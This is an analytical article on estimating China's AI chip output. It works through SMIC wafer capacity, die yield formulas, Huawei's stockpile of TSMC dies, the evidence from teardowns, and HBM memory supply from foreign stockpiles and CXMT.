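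When SMIC talks about AI now, it may mean chips other than processors. In November 2026 its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said demand for AI-related chips had pushed revenue above the company's forecast. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) lists specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, which mostly manage power, as examples.

### Why the numbers are missing

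Huawei belongs to its employees, so it has no stock-market investors to inform. Its annual report does not give Ascend sales, and the few numbers it releases tend to come in speeches. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* translates one from August 2025, in which the board member Tao Jingwen said that Huawei had installed more than 238,000 Ascend cards in Guizhou province, with 75.8 EFLOPS of computing power (an EFLOPS is a million TFLOPS). Tao did not name the model, but division gives a hint:

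75,800,000 TFLOPS ÷ 238,000 ≈ 318 TFLOPS per card

The usual 16-bit figure for the Ascend 910B is 320, so most of the cards were probably 910Bs. The speech thus gives a minimum for the number of Ascends in existence, but does not show when Huawei made them.

Sanctions give SMIC and its suppliers a reason to disclose little about advanced chip production. The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 and placed some of its affiliates under stricter Entity List restrictions in 2024. SMIC warns shareholders that tighter rules could cut off equipment and materials. The equipment controls depend partly on what the exporter knows, so if SMIC announced which plants make 7 nm chips, a foreign supplier could no longer claim not to know. This motive is an inference, and Shilov suggests another explanation, that 14 nm sales were too small to report separately. That could explain why SMIC merged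 the two figures, but it is a less convincing reason for publishing nothing about advanced nodes in 2026.

Complex ownership also makes production hard to see. SMIC's profile on the Shanghai exchange mentions an "effectively controlled" joint venture for advanced nodes in Shanghai. This is probably SMSC, in which SMIC holds 40.06%. Separate accounts for SMSC would come close to showing SMIC's advanced revenue, but the annual report merges its figures with those of four other partly owned companies, for a combined $6.4 billion. Huawei's network is even harder to follow. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei had three chip factories under construction, which together would exceed SMIC's output on comparable lines. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs such plants, and describe a growing set of shell companies around them. An estimate based on SMIC alone would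 miss these factories, but anyone who includes them has to guess whether they are in mass production or still doing pilot runs, a doubt that Geopolitechs also raises.

Even with perfect figures for advanced wafers, we could not work out the number of AI chips, because SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors and AI dies with the same processes. Huawei could shift wafers from one to the other without changing SMIC's total. Smartphones fell from 16.9% of SMIC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 14.3% in the third, while computers and tablets rose from 15.6% to 18.3%. A shift towards AI processors could explain these changes, but so could weak phone sales and strong laptop sales.

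Stockpiles also make annual totals harder to interpret. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei built its Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025 largely from stockpiled TSMC dies. They also expected SMIC to make dies in 2025 that Huawei could not finish for lack of memory. Cambricon, which unlike Huawei publishes figures, reported growth rates that imply it produced about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 39,000. The difference of about 14,000 units probably came from earlier stock. Epoch AI attributes it to small chips for devices outside data centres, but the production figure includes those chips too.

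### Who benefits from a wrong number

Everyone who publishes a figure for Chinese chip production has some interest in whether it is high or low. The table separates documented interests from those that are only inferred.

| | Reason to give a high figure | Reason to give a low figure |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | To win customers. Documented: Tao told business customers that Chinese hardware could largely overcome US restrictions. | To avoid tighter controls and questions about foreign parts. Inferred. |
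| Chinese officials | To show that self-sufficiency is working. Inferred. | To get controls relaxed. Partly documented: Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to loosen the memory controls. |
| US officials | To justify stricter controls. Inferred. | To show that existing controls work. Inferred. |
| Nvidia | To argue that bans only help Huawei. Documented: Huang made this argument and valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. | To reassure investors about competition. Inferred. |
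| Analysts with clients | To support calls for stricter controls, or the share prices of Chinese chip companies. The calls are documented, the effect on figures is inferred. | To show that a particular control is working and deserves enforcement. Same status. |

None of this shows that anyone has knowingly published a false number. Patel and colleagues sell their research and call for tighter controls in the same report. They estimate that SMIC could make dies for millions of Ascend chips but that a memory shortage would keep Huawei below one million finished chips in 2026. Both numbers support their case for controlling memory. They also explain more of their reasoning than most, which is why Epoch AI gives their figures extra weight. The bank analysts who estimate Cambricon's sales don't publish their models.

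Estimates of Chinese chip production can differ because they count different things. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 Ascends, far below most analysts' estimates. The low figure suited officials who wanted to show that export controls were working, but Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, without TSMC dies or foreign memory.

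### Seven things to count

"Chip production" can refer to any of these:

- Capacity, in wafer starts per month
- Wafers started, which may be fewer than capacity allows. SMIC's utilisation rate uses wafers that come out, which entered the factory months earlier.
- Good dies
- Finished packages that pass their final tests
- Units shipped to customers, often inside cards or servers
- Units running, meaning chips that someone has installed, powered and kept in working order
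- H100e, for any of the last three

Even well-informed people mix up these counts. Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwell chips, counting the two dies in each package separately. Amazon said its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean they had arrived or were running.

A hypothetical batch shows how far the totals can differ. Its numbers are invented except for the die size, which is roughly that of the Ascend 950. The factory making it can start 1,200 wafers a month.

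- In September 2025 it starts 1,000 wafers, each with room for 140 dies of about 400 mm².
- In January 2026 the wafers are finished. Half of the 140,000 dies work, which leaves 70,000.
- In March the designer has enough memory for 20,000 chips with two dies each. One package in ten fails, so 18,000 work. The remaining 30,000 dies go into a die bank.
- In June the designer ships the 18,000 chips. By the end of the year customers are running 15,000 of them, and the rest are waiting for electricity.
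- In November more memory arrives. The banked dies go into 15,000 packages, of which 13,500 work. They ship in January 2027, and by the end of that year every chip is running.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Good dies | 0 | 70,000 | 0 |
| Finished packages | 0 | 31,500 | 0 |
| Units shipped | 0 | 18,000 | 13,500 |
| Units running at year end | 0 | 15,000 | 31,500 |
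| H100e shipped, at 0.5 per chip | 0 | 9,000 | 6,750 |

Someone could truthfully report that this factory's wafers led to 70,000, 31,500 or 18,000 "chips" in 2026. An analyst who converted wafer starts directly into a chip count would assign all the chips to 2025, when the factory had not yet finished any dies.

The best measure of domestic production is the number of working packages that Chinese designers complete in a calendar year. It counts each chip once and reflects shortages of both dies and memory. Chips with TSMC dies should be counted separately, because they reflect what Huawei could obtain rather than what SMIC can make. The number of running chips is a better measure of the computing power available to developers, but it is harder to find. ChinaTalk, for example, adds up chips acquired over several years without deducting those that have failed.

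Chip counts should be converted to H100e last, separately for each chip model, with the number format stated. For example, a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 PFLOPS (thousands of TFLOPS) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit numbers, or 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit numbers.

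### What each kind of evidence can establish

The order below reflects how well each kind of evidence can establish a number of finished chips. For other questions the order changes.

1. Company filings can give an actual total, and a listed company risks penalties if it falsifies one. Cambricon's unit counts are the best evidence of this kind for any Chinese AI chip. Filings answer only the questions that a company chooses or has to answer, as SMIC's show.

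2. Customs data can establish how many machines or how much memory legally crossed a border, and when. This helps to set a ceiling on what Chinese factories could build with imported parts. The records miss smuggling and usually don't identify the final user, and goods that travel through a third country can look like trade with that country.

3. Teardowns can establish who made the dies and memory in a particular chip. A single chip can disprove a claim that Huawei has stopped using foreign parts, which no filing is likely to do. It reveals almost nothing about how many similar chips exist.

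4. Satellite images can establish that a factory or data centre exists, how large it is and roughly when it opened. They cannot show a factory's yield or process node. In the Trainium2 case, Epoch AI also had to guess what share of Amazon's chips were at the two sites it could see.

5. Leaks from unnamed people can reveal plans that appear nowhere else. Bloomberg reported, for instance, that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026. But a target is not production, and readers can't judge the motives of a source they can't identify.

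6. Analysts' models contain little new evidence of their own. They are useful for checking whether wafers, yields, memory and sales fit together, and a model with published assumptions lets others change one and see what happens. When several models agree, they may simply share an input, such as the same guess about SMIC's yield.

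## Estimating processor dies from factory capacity, yield and foreign stocks

To estimate how many AI chips Chinese factories could supply, analysts usually start with wafers and follow them to the finished package:

chips per year = wafers allocated × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

The result is an upper limit on the number of processors finished with domestic dies, because a memory shortage can leave good dies unused in a die bank. It excludes foreign dies, such as those Huawei obtained from TSMC.

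Outsiders know some of these inputs far better than others:

- Wafers allocated means the wafers that a foundry devotes to AI dies in a year, or its advanced capacity multiplied by the share that AI chips get. Neither number is public. Analysts infer capacity from the machines a factory has bought and from conversations with suppliers. The calculation also assumes that the advanced lines run close to full, as SMIC's factories did on average in the second quarter of 2026, at 93.7%, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.
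- Dies per wafer follows from the area of the die, which anyone with a sample can measure.
- Die yield is a trade secret. Outsiders rely on leaks, or scale up from a smaller chip.
- For packaging yield, Epoch AI assumes 80% at Huawei.
- Dies per chip is one for the Ascend 910B and two for the 910C and 950.

### Why large dies fail more often

A speck of dust or a misprinted line can ruin a die. Suppose that such defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, and that a single one is enough to kill a die of area A. Now divide the die into n tiny squares. Each square has a defect with probability AD ÷ n, so the probability that every square is clean is:

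(1 − AD ÷ n)ⁿ

As the squares get smaller and n grows, this approaches a simple exponential:

yield = exp(−A × D)

Doubling the area squares the yield. A design that yields 50% would yield only 25% at twice the size.

Epoch AI applies this to the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm², or 1.37 cm². It assumes that 70% of these dies work, which implies:

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26 defects per cm²

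At the same defect density, a die of 800 mm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, would yield:

exp(−8 × 0.26) ≈ 12%

The 70% is an assumption for the sake of illustration, and so is everything that follows from it.

Actual yields can be higher or lower than the exponential formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, so some dies have several and more of the others have none. A common formula for clustered defects is (1 + AD ÷ α)^−α, where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2 and the same 70% yield for the phone chip, a 665 mm² die would yield 26%, compared with 18% under the exponential formula. Designers can also make a faulty die usable by switching off the damaged part, and Huawei sells versions of the Ascend 950 with some cores disabled. But a die with no defects can still run too slowly or need too much voltage, which lowers the yield.

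Leaked yields for Chinese AI chips vary widely. *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, by Tsai and Li, cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that gave the 910C a yield of nearly 40% and a target of 60%. An earlier report put the 910B's yield at 20%, but Tom's Hardware doubted that figure in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* because production would hardly make financial sense at that level. A later report also put Cambricon's yield at about 20%, and Tom's Hardware noted that the company might still sell some of the rejected chips as weaker products.

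Under the exponential formula, a 20% yield on a 665 mm² die implies 0.24 defects per cm², and a 40% yield implies 0.14. Epoch AI's assumption of 0.26 is therefore more pessimistic than either leaked yield suggests. It is unclear whether the 40% covers only manufacturing or also packaging. If it covers both, and packaging succeeds 80% of the time, the die yield would be 50%.

### Two die sizes on the same wafer

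An advanced wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 mm². Rectangular dies don't fit neatly into a circle, so a standard approximation subtracts the loss at the edge:

dies per wafer ≈ π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)

For a 400 mm² die, the size in the Ascend 950, this gives 177 − 33, or about 143 dies per wafer (the two terms are rounded). For a 665 mm² die, the size in the 910C, it gives 106 − 26, or about 80. The table converts both counts into finished two-die chips, using Epoch AI's 0.26 defects per cm² and 80% packaging yield. All these inputs except the die sizes are illustrative.

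| | 400 mm² die | 665 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies per wafer | 143 | 80 |
| Die yield | 35% | 18% |
| Good dies per wafer | 50 | 14 |
| Working two-die chips per wafer | 20 | 5.7 |
| H100e per wafer (0.46 and 0.77 per chip) | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Chips a year from 10,000 wafers a month | 2.4 million | 0.68 million |

Cutting the die's area by 40% gives about three and a half times as many good dies per wafer. This helps explain why Huawei followed the 910C with a weaker chip. Each 950 has less computing power, but a wafer of 950 dies provides about twice as much in total as a wafer of 910C dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also presents smaller dies with advanced packaging as China's route to reasonable yields and large volumes. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, which could have a higher defect density than the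 910C's N+2 process.

The next table starts from the same 10,000 wafers a month and changes one input at a time.

| Change | 400 mm² die: chips a year | 665 mm² die: chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 million | 0.68 million |
| Half or twice the wafers | 1.2 or 4.8 million | 0.34 or 1.4 million |
| Twice or half the defect density | 0.86 or 4.1 million | 0.12 or 1.6 million |
| Packaging yield of 60% or 95% | 1.8 or 2.9 million | 0.51 or 0.81 million |
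| Die area 5% larger or smaller | 2.2 or 2.7 million | 0.59 or 0.79 million |

Wafer count and defect density affect estimated output most, and die size determines which matters more. A 1% cut in wafers always lowers output by 1%. A 1% rise in defect density lowers it by about A × D percent (die area times defect density), which is 1.0% for the smaller die and 1.7% for the larger one. The two effects are equal when A × D is 1, which corresponds to a yield of 37%. Below that yield, an error in defect density changes the estimate more than the same percentage error in wafer count.

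The errors also multiply, so someone who knows both numbers only to within a factor of two could estimate the output of 950-size chips at anywhere from 0.4 million to 8 million a year.

### How many wafers SMIC has

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ widely, partly because they differ in scope. Patel and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, model SMIC's lines at 7 nm and below and call their numbers conservative. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* relies on two unnamed sources and covers "relatively advanced" chips across the country. The bank UBS bases its estimate on conversations in the industry. Tom's Hardware, in *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, interprets the UBS range as including 22 nm and 28 nm lines, which cannot make competitive AI chips.

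| Source and date | Wafers a month | Covers | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | Analysts' model |
| Nikkei Asia, February 2026 | Under 20,000, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years | China, "relatively advanced" | Unnamed people |
| UBS, for 2025 | 30,000–50,000 | China, probably including 22 and 28 nm | Analysts' industry contacts |

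Nikkei Asia doesn't say that its wafer figure is monthly, though that is the usual unit and Tom's Hardware reads it that way. If UBS did include the older lines, SMIC's 7 nm capacity must be well below 30,000–50,000, which would fit Nikkei Asia's number better than SemiAnalysis's.

One reason for SemiAnalysis's higher figure is that Chinese factories have bought a lot of equipment. Patel and colleagues say that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls six months late or not at all, so Chinese companies could order years' worth of machines in the meantime. But machines don't add capacity until they are part of a working production line. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment early and might not have the supporting tools to put it into production lines that year. An estimate based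 on purchases could therefore overstate real capacity.

The formula can also reveal mistakes. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would let SMIC produce "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 candidates per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, even with no defects. They probably meant per year. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* attributes another impossible figure to SemiAnalysis, that half of SMIC's output would yield over 5 million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2026 at a yield below 50%. Half of 60,000 wafers a month for three months gives 7.2 million candidates, so fewer than 3.6 million dies would be good.

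### Why processors look plentiful to one analyst and scarce to another

JP Morgan forecasts far fewer dies than SemiAnalysis does. According to Tom's Hardware, the bank's analysts predicted in 2025 that Huawei would get 600,000 to 650,000 dies from Chinese factories that year and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, counted in units of 700 mm². They expected Cambricon to get 25,000 to 30,000 large chips in 2025 and 300,000 to 350,000 in 2026.

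Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, though not all of them would become finished products. If they counted each 910C as two dies, the total is about 2.5 million dies. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, puts this SemiAnalysis estimate at up to 1.5 million dies. Both figures are more than twice JP Morgan's.

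A 300 mm wafer holds about 76 dies of 700 mm². At 0.26 defects per cm², about 12 of them would work, and Huawei would need 5,600 wafers a month to meet JP Morgan's 2026 forecast. At a 40% yield, it would need only 2,300. These figures are 4–9% of the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have, so low yield alone can't explain why JP Morgan's forecast is so low. The bank must be assuming that SMIC has far fewer advanced wafers, or that Huawei's AI dies get a small share of them.

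Phones are the main competing use for those wafers. At Epoch AI's assumed yield, one wafer gives about 320 working Kirin dies. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and supplying an illustrative 40 million would use about 10,400 wafers a month. That is about a sixth of 60,000 wafers a month, which leaves plenty for AI, but more than half of any total below 20,000.

Patel and colleagues treat this split as a choice. They accept that SMIC gives Ascend dies a fairly small share because smaller phone dies make better business sense for now. But they argue that Huawei could cut back on phone chips with little strategic harm to China, because rivals such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still have theirs made at TSMC. They also believe that Huawei gets its server processors and network switches from TSMC through shell companies, which frees more capacity at SMIC. Their large totals are estimates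 of what SMIC could make if it gave priority to AI, while JP Morgan's look more like a forecast of what Huawei will receive.

Other buyers are also waiting for SMIC's 7nm capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call it a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. According to Nikkei Asia's sources, central and local governments help decide how much each company gets. Huawei comes first, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and several smaller designers.

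This suggests that both views may be right about different companies. Epoch AI's median forecast for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. At the illustrative yields above, making them would take 4,400 wafers a month, which SMIC could supply even if Nikkei Asia's low figure is correct. With twice the defect density, it would take 12,500, and Huawei would have to forgo making many of its phones. Huawei therefore probably has enough processor dies unless SMIC has both very poor yields and little capacity. A designer with low priority at SMIC could be short of dies in either case.

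### Eight months from wafer to chip

JP Morgan's analysts also think SMIC is slow, taking about six months from wafer start to completed chip and two more for packaging and assembly into modules. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC needs 90 to 100 days for a 7 nm-class wafer and another 30 to 60 days for advanced packaging, and suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better lithography machines or a less efficient factory.

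A long production cycle does not reduce a factory's steady output. If SMIC starts 10,000 wafers a month and takes six months to process each one, it has 60,000 in progress, and 10,000 still come out every month. But while a factory is expanding, its output lags behind its capacity. Suppose that SMIC's capacity rises evenly from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 at the end of 2026. Chips that Huawei finishes in December 2026 come from wafers that entered the factory in April, when capacity was 50,000. Estimating December's chip output from December's capacity would overstate it by a fifth.

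Slow production also delays improvements in yield, because engineers who change an early step wait months to see the effect on finished dies. JP Morgan counts dies at the wafer stage, so some of its 2026 total would reach customers only in 2027.

### Factories outside SMIC

SMIC will not remain the only source. The Financial Times reported that the first of three plants for Huawei would start production by the end of 2025 and the other two in 2026. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* adds that the plants' ownership was unclear and that Huawei denied planning plants of its own. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022.

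Nikkei Asia names two companies with links to Huawei, but its descriptions of them don't provide wafer counts. PengXinWei runs research and pilot lines. Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city government, aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, plans to have 7 nm capacity for a few thousand wafers a month at its subsidiary Huali by the end of 2026, and the chip designer Biren is already using the line for prototypes, according to the Reuters story in Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*. The Decoder, citing the same reporting, says Huawei is working with Hua Hong on the technology. Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. That could shorten Hua Hong's development by some years, though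 a new line usually starts with low yields even when the process is proven.

At the yields in the table above, even a small line processing 3,000 wafers a month would produce more than 700,000 chips of the 950's size in a year, or about 200,000 if only 10% of the dies worked. Because of the long production cycle, almost none of these chips would be finished before 2027. Estimates should give each new factory its own starting date and yield rather than simply adding its planned wafers to SMIC's.

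### The TSMC die bank

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when US rules cut Huawei off. But in October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and in November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2025).

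Reuters' sources said the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's 910B, and that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei (heise online, *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*).

A foundry can't always tell whose product a die is for, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* argues that this order should have made TSMC suspicious. The die had tens of billions of transistors, which makes it very expensive to develop, and the order came from a little-known company affiliated with a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC later also dropped PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, after an internal investigation.

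Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained range from 2 million to 3 million. US government officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. CSIS estimated that these would make about 750,000 finished chips, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Each 910C uses two dies, so this estimate implies that about a quarter of the dies would be lost in packaging. Patel and colleagues later put the total at more than 2.9 million dies.

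Huawei's spending provides a rough check on the die estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. At an assumed $10,000 each, that would buy 50,000 wafers with 4 million candidate dies. A 50% yield would give 2 million good dies. Getting 2.9 million would require a 73% yield, which implies about 0.05 defects per cm². That defect density is very low, though TSMC's 7 nm process was mature by then and Huawei could use partly defective dies. Both totals are possible, but 2.9 million is near the upper end of what $500 million could buy.

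Even 2 million dies is a lot for SMIC. At 14 good dies per wafer, it would need about 17,000 wafers a month for a year to replace 2.9 million dies of 665 mm².

The size of the bank also affects what we can conclude about SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Treating all the 2024 chips as 910Bs gives:

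507,000 + 152,000 + (2 × 653,000) ≈ 1.97 million dies

With a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million dies. A bank of 2.9 million could have covered both years without any dies from SMIC. McGuire raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies. If the bank held only 2 million, SMIC must have supplied at least half a million.

Huawei began 2026 with perhaps 400,000 dies in stock if SMIC made almost nothing in 2025, or about 2 million or more if SMIC made the 1.5 million or more that SemiAnalysis expected. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. After that, unless Huawei finds another intermediary, the foreign part of the estimate falls to zero, and new Ascends depend on dies from Chinese factories, including any already in stock.

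### What the teardowns can establish

TechInsights (2025) finished its first analysis of the newer 910C in August 2025. In October it announced that it had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Notebookcheck reports that TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had examined in October 2024, not a more recent one. TSMC has an obvious interest in that answer, but it is consistent with Huawei still using up an old stockpile.

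Transistor dimensions are strong evidence of a chip's origin because they differ between manufacturing processes and a company can't easily disguise them, even if it prints a different name on the package. Ahmad and Wagner, for example, measured rows of transistors 228 nm high on SMIC's N+3, compared with 252 nm on N+2 and 240 nm on TSMC's N6.

A few samples are much weaker evidence of what share of all 910Cs contain TSMC dies. If only 37% did, a lab that picked three chips at random would still find TSMC dies in all three about 5% of the time. Ten matching chips would be better evidence, since a share below 74% would produce that result less than 5% of the time. But teardown labs take the chips they can get, so their samples aren't random, and several chips from one seller may come from the same batch.

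Even the exact share of 910Cs that contain TSMC dies would not give the number of chips. If the share were 80%, Huawei could have made 100,000 910Cs or a million. The share can also change quickly. TechInsights' samples all date from before October 2025, so they can't show whose dies went into the 910Cs that Huawei packaged afterwards.

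## Estimating how many chips the memory supply allows

Huawei can only use its processor dies if it has memory to package with them. The number of chips it can finish therefore depends on whichever of the two runs out first:

chips = min(good processor dies ÷ dies per chip, good memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × packaging yield

If Huawei has dies for 2 million chips but memory for only 300,000, a better yield at SMIC would add to its stock of unused dies but not to the number of finished chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that in 2026 Chinese factories could supply dies for more than 5 million 910Cs, but that domestic HBM would be enough for only about 300,000.

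By then Beijing had already asked Washington for looser controls on HBM, but not on lithography machines or access to TSMC. Later reports also point to a memory shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei was quoting more than RMB 250,000 (about $37,000) for a 950DT card in September 2026, 20–50% more than two months earlier. Memory prices were rising worldwide, so this alone doesn't show that Huawei was short of HBM stacks. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes stronger evidence, a report that Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM, which it would have little reason to do if it had enough.

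Estimators must apply the formula to each chip model separately, because the memory isn't interchangeable. A 910C needs eight stacks of 16 GB, the 96 GB version of the 950DT needs four faster stacks of 24 GB, and the 950PR probably needs no HBM. The result can also differ between companies, because small designers have low priority at SMIC.

### Where stacking loses yield

Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, divides HBM into three parts: the DRAM dies that hold the data, a base die underneath that routes signals in and out, and the packaging that joins them. The factory first makes DRAM much as it would for a laptop. It then etches narrow vertical holes through the dies and fills them with metal so power and signals can pass between layers. It adds tiny metal bumps to connect the layers, grinds the wafers down to tens of microns, and stacks eight or twelve dies on each base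 die.

The vertical connections in HBM take up space. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) compares two SK Hynix products and finds that ordinary DDR4 memory holds 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while HBM3 holds 0.16. A wafer of HBM therefore stores only about half as much data as a wafer of DDR4, even if every die works.

Many dies don't work, but the factory can test them before stacking so that a bad die doesn't ruin a whole stack. Without that test, an immature process would produce almost no working HBM. If 35% of dies worked and a factory stacked eight at random, all eight would work in only 0.02% of stacks.

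A failure during stacking is more expensive, because it can ruin all the good dies in the stack. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, the yield for eight layers on a base die is:

0.99⁸ ≈ 92%

Twelve layers give about 89%. Real losses grow faster than this, because slight tilts that are harmless in one layer can add up over several.

Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, assume that 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly:

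0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25%

If bonding caused all the assembly losses, each bond would succeed about 96% of the time, and only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive assembly. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two unnamed people who put CXMT's yield for the newer HBM3E at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. The CXMT estimate is close to Wang and colleagues' figure, but it is for a different product, and the two yields may not cover the same steps.

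CXMT may improve with practice. According to Zakaria, CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's bonding method, which heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Samsung and Micron bond one layer at a time, which is slower. SK Hynix spent years developing its compound with a Japanese supplier that serves it exclusively, so CXMT has to develop its own compound with a different partner.

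### The stockpile from before the controls

Most of the HBM in Huawei's chips so far came from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies obtained 13 million foreign stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. Samsung shipped 7 million of these between 2 December 2024, when BIS announced the HBM controls, and 31 December, the deadline for full compliance.

*High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) also gives 13 million, but attributes all of them to Samsung. The two counts may share a source, so one may not independently confirm the other.

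At eight stacks per 910C, the stockpile would support:

13,000,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

That is before packaging losses. With Epoch AI's assumed packaging yield of 80%, it falls to 1.3 million. Huawei also had to share the stockpile with other Chinese companies and had used much of it by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's calculation of what remained runs as follows:

- Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
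- From late 2024 to the end of 2025 it made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each. Allowing for failed packages, they used 1.5 million stacks.
- It also made 610,000 910Cs with eight stacks each, which used 6.1 million.
- That left 2.8 million stacks at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 working 910Cs.

At the 2025 rate of production, 280,000 910Cs would take less than six months to make, so Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

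The remainder is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in either changes it a lot. Huawei had enough memory left for only 150,000 chips if it received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, and for 410,000 if it received 90%.

The estimate of past production matters just as much. If all the 2024 chips are treated as 910Bs, Patel and colleagues' shipment figures imply that Huawei used about 9.8 million stacks in 2024 and 2025. Subtracting these from 10.4 million leaves enough memory for fewer than 60,000 910Cs, which is consistent with their forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts only chips made from late 2024 onwards, which makes more sense if Huawei made the earlier chips with memory that isn't part of the 13 million stacks.

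### What CXMT and XMC can add

Once Huawei runs out of foreign HBM stacks, it depends on Chinese HBM and whatever it can smuggle. The usual forecast of CXMT's capacity comes from Wang and colleagues. The table gives wafer starts per month at the end of each year.

| End of | Wafers for HBM | All CXMT wafers | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
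| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

CXMT has commercial reasons to move more slowly. Ordinary DRAM gives more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and earned higher margins in 2026. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary DRAM made up about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025, and the prospectus for the company's stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. They assume in their forecast that the government will press CXMT to make HBM anyway. This is a plausible political judgement, but the filings don't confirm it.

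XMC, the smaller maker, is affiliated with Huawei's HBM effort, and SJSemi packages its stacks. In August 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall* described their capacity as suited to research and development rather than high-volume production. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei.

To turn wafers into stacks, take the HBM3 footprint of about 121 mm² as the size of a die. A 300 mm wafer then has room for about 520 dies. With Wang and colleagues' yields:

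520 × 0.35 ÷ 8 × 0.70 ≈ 16 stacks per wafer

Estimating 2026 output means multiplying this by the number of wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, because Epoch AI allows five months from wafer start to finished chip. If CXMT's HBM capacity rose steadily from almost nothing to 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and then to about 20,000 by the end of July, it started about 100,000 wafers in that period. Multiplying 30,000 wafers a month by twelve would give 360,000, which is too high because CXMT reaches that capacity only at the end of 2026.

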